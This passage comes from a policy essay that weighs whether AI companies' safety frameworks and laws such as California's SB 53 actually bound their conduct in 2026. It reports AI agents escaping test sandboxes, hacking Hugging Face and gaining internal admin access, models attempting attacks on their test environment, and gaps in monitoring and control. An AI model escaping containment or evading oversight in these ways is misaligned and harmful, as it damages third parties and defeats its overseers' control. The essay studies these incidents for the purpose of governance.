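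Anthropic loosened the restriction as it found ways to sell the model's other abilities separately. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, after the first 50 or so had found over 10,000 serious flaws (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It then released a later model in two forms. According to Anthropic's system card for the pair, Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. A company that can split a model this way gives up much less revenue by restricting its dangerous abilities. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

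In the Mythos case, Anthropic's executives saw a danger that their own policy had just stopped covering. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a dangerous product when no rule requires it, but it does little to support frameworks.

### What the US government ordered

Anthropic had been discussing Mythos Preview with US officials, so a government order is another possible explanation for its restricted release. However, the main federal measure was an executive order issued in June 2026, too late to explain the April decision. It required agencies to develop a classified method for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic policy group, reports that developers of such models could give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners.

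The scheme is voluntary, but a company that wants government contracts or goodwill may find it awkward to refuse. To outsiders, a model delayed 30 days for officials will look like one its developer is holding back out of caution.

The government may also have acted more directly. In the essay *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, the Dutch blogger Vonk (2026) mentions in passing that the US government had Fable 5 pulled in June. This remark is weak evidence. If it is correct, the withdrawal was the government's decision and does not show how binding Anthropic's policy is.

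### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026). This harmed another business before OpenAI had to decide whether to release anything.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before Astra, so this requirement did not cover the models that broke into Hugging Face.

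OpenAI later evaluated the protections its public products used at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had the protections it needed but left them off during the test.

The monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI was watching its largest training runs and its staff's use of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest activities, but not every run in which a model could use tools. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admitted that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. Any system of thresholds has this weakness, because the company chooses protections to match its estimate of a model's ability. If the estimate is too low, the protections will be too weak.

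Testing was itself part of the danger, because testers often remove a model's restrictions to find out what it can do. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had its own incidents that summer with models it was deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped from internal test environments. Frameworks depend on tests of dangerous abilities, but the companies had written most of their safeguards for what happens after those tests.

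Both leading companies then tightened their controls. OpenAI's teams must now pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and it cut most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026). It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features. Fortune reports that those changes began in April, three months before the breach, so the breach can't have caused all of them.

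Anthropic also paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company had said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. As with Mythos, Anthropic did more than it thought its policy required.

### The Astra rating and the pause in training

OpenAI was developing Astra when the breach happened, though Astra was unrelated to it. This overlap makes it hard to tell which of the company's measures came from the framework, but the dates help.

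| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | To secure the places where it trains and tests models |
| 7 August | Paused internal Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
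| 18 August | Was still holding back its largest planned training run | It wanted more evidence of the models' behaviour and of its safeguards |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | The new requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and limited access to its advanced cyber abilities | Further tests had confirmed the danger |

The two-week pause got a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI linked the pause to the breach, and almost any company would have stopped to repair its defences after a breach. The longer hold on the large run is harder to attribute, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the breach and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down.

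The measures of 7 August are much better evidence. OpenAI's general monitoring rule covers only training and tests. Once the company concluded that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools, including ordinary use by staff. OpenAI adopted the general rule because of the breach, but it made the extension after a finding under the framework. That finding came from results only a few days old, and OpenAI announced those results the day after reaching its conclusion. The response was also consistent with the framework's rule on development.

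Even so, OpenAI was a little late. If Astra had these abilities before the August tests revealed them, it acquired them under weaker controls. A rule about development can take effect in time only if the company tests often enough to notice when a model is approaching a threshold.

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring adds a 20 per cent overhead, but only to the computing power that OpenAI monitors. If monitoring covered half of OpenAI's use of models, the overhead would be about 10 per cent of the total.

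The limits on Astra's use also had drawbacks. Only a small group of testers got its full cyber abilities at first, and OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. OpenAI sees selling cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so it was restricting something it badly wanted to sell. However, selling cyber defence also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to be seen taking hacking seriously.

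OpenAI and Anthropic had other reasons to be careful in public, since both were preparing to sell shares on the stock market and another breach would have been at least embarrassing. OpenAI's posts describe plans for government agencies to test Astra but mention no order to slow down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, instead recalled that the company had always said it would act if abilities outstripped safety, and Karnofsky had hoped that past statements would put this kind of pressure on companies.

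OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it declared them adequate 25 days after it first raised the alarm. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests from people trying to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers also tempted both models to attack the systems around a test instead of doing the task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra in none. These are large improvements, and OpenAI has further layers of protection behind them. But the framework doesn't specify what figure is sufficient, so an outsider can't tell whether Astra would have failed with a refusal rate of 85 per cent, or 70.

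The framework had an effect here, but a smaller one than "OpenAI paused training" suggests. It probably led to the extra controls on Astra and some of the delay.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced three measures that some news reports treated as one. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse, which Amodei wrote were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

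Of the three decisions, the pause on releases is the closest to the subject of Anthropic's policy, which covers filters at length, but nothing here shows that the policy required the pause. The policy requires filters at least as robust as the first generation of classifiers, while Amodei appealed to a higher standard that the company believes in but has not quantified. The policy's promises to delay apply only to models past the threshold for automated AI research. Amodei instead described the company's actions as first steps towards following the legislation he was proposing.

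Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. However, smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had announced Fable 5.2 three weeks before, so its customers had something new to use in the meantime.

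Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). This is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, because other news may have moved the price. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions rumours the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

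Amodei said the training delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it. The company was under other pressures, however. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, after raising $81 billion. On the day of its debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against the use of AI to build more capable AI. Days before the debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. METR had just published its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Johnson reads the announcement partly as an attempt to get other companies to call for a larger slowdown.

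None of this means the pause was insincere. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is a large sacrifice to make for good publicity. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that are not obvious. It is very difficult to tell from outside which of these happened in November.

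In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it made such a pause nine months later. A company can evidently show restraint without having promised it. With a written commitment, though, outsiders would have known when the pause should end. Amodei promised to extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but only Anthropic knows how much progress would be enough. Evaluators embedded at the company could at least confirm whether training had started and what had improved by then.

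### Rating the cases

| Case | Did the company follow the framework's terms? | Was it costly? | Is it hard to explain otherwise? | Did the framework matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Moderately | Partly; the danger was a reason in itself, but preparation began early | Probably |
| Mythos restrictions, from April 2026 | No; Anthropic said its policy did not require them | Yes | No; the danger and possible lawsuits explain them | Hardly |
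| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | The rule on safeguards during development had not yet applied to any model | The harm fell on another company | Does not apply | No; the harm came outside its main checks |
| Astra, August 2026 | Yes, from 7 August | Yes | Partly; the breach explains the two-week pause but not the extra monitoring | Yes, for some of the measures |
| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | Its policy did not clearly require it | Probably | No; critics, new shareholders and a campaign for legislation are all possible reasons | Little sign of it |

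No case passes all three parts of the test cleanly. In the two best cases, the company had written down a specific danger and a specific response before it encountered the model. In the two cases where Anthropic went beyond its policy, it relied on the judgement of its executives, who might decide differently next time.

Five cases from two companies can't support a general rule, and those companies wrote most of the evidence. The breach is a partial exception because it happened to someone else. For the other cases, we know the dates and restrictions fairly well, but we have only the companies' own accounts of their reasons.

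The public record omits decisions that nobody announced. Suppose a framework requires restraint in ten cases, and the company complies in five and finds a way around it in the other five. If the company publicises four of the cases in which it complied, and one of the evasions comes to light, outsiders will see it comply in four cases out of five, although the true rate is one in two. The record can also understate a framework's effect. Staff may postpone a model, or never propose a risky launch, because they know the framework would not allow it, and no outsider will hear about it.

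Companies already produce records that outsiders could use to check some of these decisions, such as the recommendations that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes to the company's leadership. If OpenAI published the date and substance of each recommendation, even months later and without technical details, outsiders could see whether it came before the decision and how often the leadership rejected the group's advice.

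## What changes when a law refers to the frameworks

Companies have little reason to volunteer records that could embarrass them, so outsiders may need a law to get them. California passed the first such American law for frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

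### How a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 gives legal force to whatever a large developer writes in its own framework. The developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, but the law sets no capability thresholds and prescribes no safeguards. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it breaks any of these rules, the state's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text.

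Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will check whether each new model could help with biological weapons, then releases a model without the check. Before 2026, a watchdog could complain, but the company could ignore it. Now the Attorney General can sue the company for breaking its framework. Falsely claiming that the check took place is a second violation, unless the company made the claim in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. This exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its framework could still be liable for not following it.

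If a company never promised an outside check in its framework, it breaks no promise by skipping one. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company approaches using outside assessors, but the company can describe a weak approach.

### What SB 53 covers

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Better training methods produce the same ability with less computing, so a very capable model could fall below the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions.

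The framework must address ten subjects, most of which already appear in the voluntary documents, such as thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights and internal governance. It must also cover risks from models that only the company's staff use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped its developer's control. Anthropic's current policy sets no casualty or damage figures.

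By the time it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. xAI published its Grok 4 system card six weeks after deploying the model, and a delay like that could now be a violation.

Under the law, deploying a model includes giving it to a third party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This definition is more precise than Anthropic's policy was in the case of Mythos Preview, but a lawyer could still argue over whether Anthropic's partners were using the model or evaluating it.

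Companies must publish any material change to a framework, with a justification, within 30 days. They don't need anyone's permission to make the change.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents.

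SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it.

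The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025) criticised these changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Employees can safely report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators or journalists, so the new protection would not obviously help a researcher dismissed for what they told METR.

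The same round of amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report on each frontier model, but they face no fine under that clause if they don't.

### The breach that nobody had to report

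OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is because the law's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk only if it reaches 50 casualties or $1 billion.

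One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. A stricter official might have tried to use this category because the agents got out of a controlled environment, but OpenAI was testing their ability to hack at the time.

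According to the Assembly's analysis, the late amendments limited some categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm". This limit is a drawback in a law about catastrophes. Aviation regulators learn from near misses because crashes are rare, and an AI regulator that hears only about injuries will learn very little until a catastrophe happens. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's original bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

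OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law on 21 August 2026, the first major developer to do so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger protections throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal security.

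OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of these incidents, covering only model conduct capable of getting past another organisation's security controls and compromising its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face breach but exclude an attack on the developer's own systems, although California alleges that OpenAI's agents once gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

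The request was still a real change of position, and it would have exposed OpenAI to duties that it had just failed to meet in practice. It also suited OpenAI, which had already decided to pay for much more monitoring after the breach, because a law would make its competitors pay for monitoring too. That doesn't make the proposal a bad one. When a company has to pay for a safeguard anyway, both the company and the public can benefit if its rivals have to adopt it.

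### The first year of enforcement

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex | SB 53 |
| August | State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, and California opened a formal investigation | No violation of SB 53 announced |
| September | The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out promised risk assessments for Astra | SB 53 |
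| 29 September | California served OpenAI with a subpoena | Part of the investigation |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

In February, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards described in its framework, an early test of the duty to comply. The framework calls for special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level.

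OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it conceded to Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report on the model, the company had said that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified this before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

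OpenAI may have read its framework correctly, but it published that reading in a document released with the model in dispute. A company that can settle an ambiguity this way has less need to amend its framework, and so less need to publicly justify an amendment. The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

Neither accusation has led to a publicly known fine. One likely reason is the lack of routine checking. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The record so far fits that prediction well. A nonprofit made both accusations from public documents, and the breach became known because OpenAI disclosed it.

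Officials responded much more forcefully to the breach. In a letter of 4 August, several states complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and later served a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta also said at the time that his office was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

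California Attorney General Bonta then sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

In a case that is only weeks old, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Both claims concern broken assurances, the subject of SB 53, but Bonta could have made them without that law. Companies that published safety promises were therefore already taking some legal risk before SB 53, because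 a promise that misleads customers can be unlawful without a law specific to AI.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint accuses the company of withholding details and answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted messages. Most of these losses of control would fall outside SB 53's definition of a reportable incident if they injured nobody. An investigator with a subpoena obtained a count that the law's reporting system, as written, would probably never have produced.

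On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment published a longer assessment, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer. It presents SB 53 as a way out of the dilemma between regulating too early, which may lock in bad rules, and regulating too late, which leaves people exposed. The law lets companies design their own risk management, generates evidence for better rules, and gives public bodies a role in checking what the companies claim.

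Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to set up much of the checking. They want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over developing better AI. They also identify choices that will shape how the law works, including which companies it covers and how detailed a framework has to be.

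One author has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves. Few people know this subject well, and the companies and the regulators recruit from the same group.

### If breaking a promise is illegal, companies may promise less

A company can avoid a fine for breaking its framework by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. Suppose a company is deciding whether to drop a promise. It sees a one in five chance that it will someday break the promise, and a one in two chance that the state would then find out and win the maximum fine of $1 million. The expected fine is therefore $100,000. If the promise helps to recruit even one good researcher, leaving it in the framework is probably worth that cost.

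The same arithmetic shows that the fine does little to make a company keep an expensive promise. If a delay would cost $20 million, paying a $1 million fine is cheaper. Under the original cap of $10 million, the promise in the example would cost the company $1 million on average. As long as companies write the standard themselves, a higher fine gives them more reason to keep a promise but also more reason to delete it.

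Lawyers consider more than expected fines. A lawsuit is expensive, produces embarrassing documents and may encourage others to sue. A cautious lawyer may therefore replace "we will" with "we may", or add a condition that only the company can judge, rather than delete a promise outright, which people would notice. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows that unclear wording can help the company that wrote it.

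Anthropic instead used two documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the regulators while keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI later did something similar with its Frontier Governance Framework.

A critic could object that this lets Anthropic promise the public more than it promises the state. If the commitments to risk reports and external reviews appear only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could abandon them without breaking the framework it submitted for compliance. Anthropic argues that it should be free to make its voluntary policy go further than the law, or differ from it, as it learns what works. This argument has some merit, because if every experimental commitment carried a legal penalty, companies would try fewer of them and lawmakers would have fewer tested ideas to copy.

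Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them. The law therefore kept a written procedure in place on subjects that Anthropic had removed from its voluntary policy, so it isn't quite accurate to call the whole compliance framework weaker.

The separation may also protect Anthropic less than it seems to. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policy seems to fit that definition. A prosecutor could argue that a company with two such documents must follow both. Even if a court disagreed, the ban on misleading statements covers any statement a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would risk breaking the law if it told the public it was following its voluntary policy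 while ignoring it.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the law's fine is a poor explanation for the change. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a pause, and by then Anthropic had a separate document for complying with the law.

### Europe puts a regulator in the room

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. These companies must evaluate and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way.

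Signatories of the code's safety chapter give their unredacted frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Before putting a model on the market, they also submit a report that assesses the model's risks and explains why they consider them acceptable. The public may see only a summary. In California, the full framework is public, but no specialised regulator examines the evidence behind each release. More people can therefore take part in holding developers to account in California, but they have less information than the AI Office does.

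The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million, which could be enough to change its decision about a release.

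However, the EU's duty to report incidents has the same kind of gap as California's. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the duty depends on one definition, whose scope is legally uncertain. A large fine is less useful if a company can plausibly argue that it had nothing to report. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agents' breach of an Australian health portal in June. LawAI thinks the uncertainty may partly explain this. It recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

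### New York, Illinois and the spread of one model

New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois enacted its version as SB 315.

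*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, adds bills in Michigan and Massachusetts to the list and finds that the state measures share core priorities with international rules. As Hubinger had expected, lawmakers built on the voluntary documents, but they also kept the main weakness of those documents, which is that the company still decides how much to promise.

AEI defends this approach because it considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A legislature that had written precise tests into law in 2023 might now be enforcing tests that every model passes or every model fails. The argument works well for test procedures but less well for duties such as reporting an escaped model to the authorities, which would have made as much sense in 2023 as it does now.

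### Proposals for standards that companies don't write

California's government no longer considers transparency enough. On 18 November it published recommendations under which the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit recursive self-improvement. A baseline would largely solve the problem of companies promising less, because none could go below the minimum, but it would also make the state responsible for getting that minimum right.

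Newsom had already signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

Lawmakers introduced several further bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz, in *RTFB* (2026), strongly endorses one, AB 1, as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". SB 27 is far more aggressive. It would limit the computing power companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, delay the use of new models for AI research, and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz endorses this bill too, but admits that a year earlier the risk of clumsy or excessive enforcement would have been too great. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium.

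Amodei has moved in the same direction. In June 2026 he argued that President Trump's executive order should go further and require tests for dangerous abilities, as Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Qualified third parties would run the tests, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk. The Decoder notes that Amodei patterned the proposal on the American aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they fly. In November he set out five principles for legislation, and California has already enacted or proposed something on each.

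| Amodei's principle | In California law | Proposed in California, November and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | SB 53 requires assessments and public summaries | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Testing and auditing | SB 813 and AB 1405 prepare for outside assessors | Mandatory independent testing |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | Independent auditors inside the companies |
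| Speed limits on recursive self-improvement | Nothing | Power to cap it; limits on computing for AI research in SB 27 |
| Pacing the frontier | Nothing | Possible limits on capability in SB 27 |

PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes the proposal in the third row, which would turn Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR into a general duty. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages similar steps but relies on pledges. If a law required a company to give auditors access, the company could no longer end that access when a review became uncomfortable.

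Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body. Its standards could affect all developers' frameworks, because SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If the three companies wrote a demanding standard, other developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they dealt with it. But every developer could cite an easy standard as proof of good practice.

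Congress could override all of these state laws, and SB 53 gives way to any federal law that does so. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and suspend for three years state and local laws specifically about developing AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it, and the next Congress does not begin until January. The draft could conflict with several of California's proposals on testing and controlling AI development.

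The effect on accountability would depend on what replaced the state laws. ARI objected in 2025 to making SB 53 the national standard, because no state could then demand more than SB 53, which lacks systematic verification. A federal law that required audits would improve on that standard. According to Newsweek, the draft targets laws written specifically for model development. Suits like Bonta's, which rely on general rules against misleading the public, might therefore survive it. For three years, they could be the main way for a state to penalise a developer that broke its commitments.

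## Whether rivalry over safety spreads better practice

California's suit against OpenAI may take years, while rival companies can react to each other within days. If Amodei is right about a race to the top, their competition already spreads good practice without help from a court. We can check this claim against the dates on which companies adopted particular practices.

### Who went first

The last row covers a practice that companies gave up. It uses the same columns because a race to the bottom should leave the same kind of evidence.

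| Practice | First | Followers, and how much later | Reason the followers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, 3 months; Google DeepMind, 8 months; nine others by December 2025 | Google DeepMind credited the wider discussion of such policies; the nine had signed the Seoul pledge |
| Stronger biological safeguards at release | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, 8 weeks | Its own framework |
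| Publishing intended model behaviour | Anthropic, May 2023 | OpenAI, 12 months; Meta has promised to | OpenAI wanted the public to understand and discuss its choices |
| Outside testing before release | OpenAI and Anthropic, March 2023 | Five more companies promised it, 4 months | Commitments to the White House |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, pledged September 2026, began October | OpenAI pledged the same within about a day; signed narrower agreements in November | For the pledge, Anthropic; for the agreements, a White House accord |
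| *Withdrawn:* keeping safety requirements whatever rivals do | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, 4 months; OpenAI, 6 months | The conduct of rivals in general |

Anthropic was first or joint first in every row, including the last. Amodei's claim requires one developer to lead and others to follow, and this supports the first half.

Which company was first depends partly on which documents count, though. OpenAI published some of its instructions to human raters in February 2023, three months before Anthropic published the short list of principles it used to train Claude. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, the constitution that replaced this list in 2026 is an extended explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. OpenAI's Model Spec, which was much longer than Anthropic's list, came out between the two, so the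 companies may have influenced each other.

Outside testing has a similar history. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's practice to GPT-4, but METR's predecessor tested both GPT-4 and Claude before their release in March 2023. The practice then grew. In a 2025 survey response, published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02*, OpenAI named five bodies that had tested o3 or worked with the company on such tests: the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

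### What the order of events can prove

Suppose two companies each adopt a practice at a random time in the same year, ignoring each other. The gap between them will average four months, and in 44 per cent of cases it will be three months or less. With five such companies, the gap between the first and the second will average two months. OpenAI's delays of three months and eight weeks are therefore about what we would expect if the companies had ignored each other.

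The companies also had reasons in common. In 2023, METR was promoting the idea of safety frameworks, and the British government had asked companies to describe their safety policies for a summit in early November. A week before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was writing a framework. In 2025, the leading companies' models were becoming dangerously good at biology at about the same time, and a company whose tests gave an alarming result would have wanted better filters regardless of what Anthropic had done.

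The table also includes only practices that at least one other company copied. Many others had not spread by 2025, which is why the peer ceiling was three times the median score. If competition over safety strongly influenced companies, more of them would have adopted provisions that took almost no effort to copy.

Better evidence would be a company that names the rival it is following, or copies an odd detail it would be unlikely to have invented itself. Amodei's story about recruits might supply this, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies that became more interested in them. He also runs the company that benefits from the story. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has "probably counterfactually improved some of the safety practices of its competitors". This carries some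 weight because it comes from a critic, but it is still an opinion about what rivals would have done otherwise.

The withdrawn practice is no easier to interpret. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, before Google DeepMind and OpenAI made similar changes, and the same arithmetic applies to the time between them. One difference is that a company with a competitor clause openly admits that competition affects its standards. As far as the documents show, none of the three companies was responding to a particular company that had lowered its standards.

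### The pledge that named a rival

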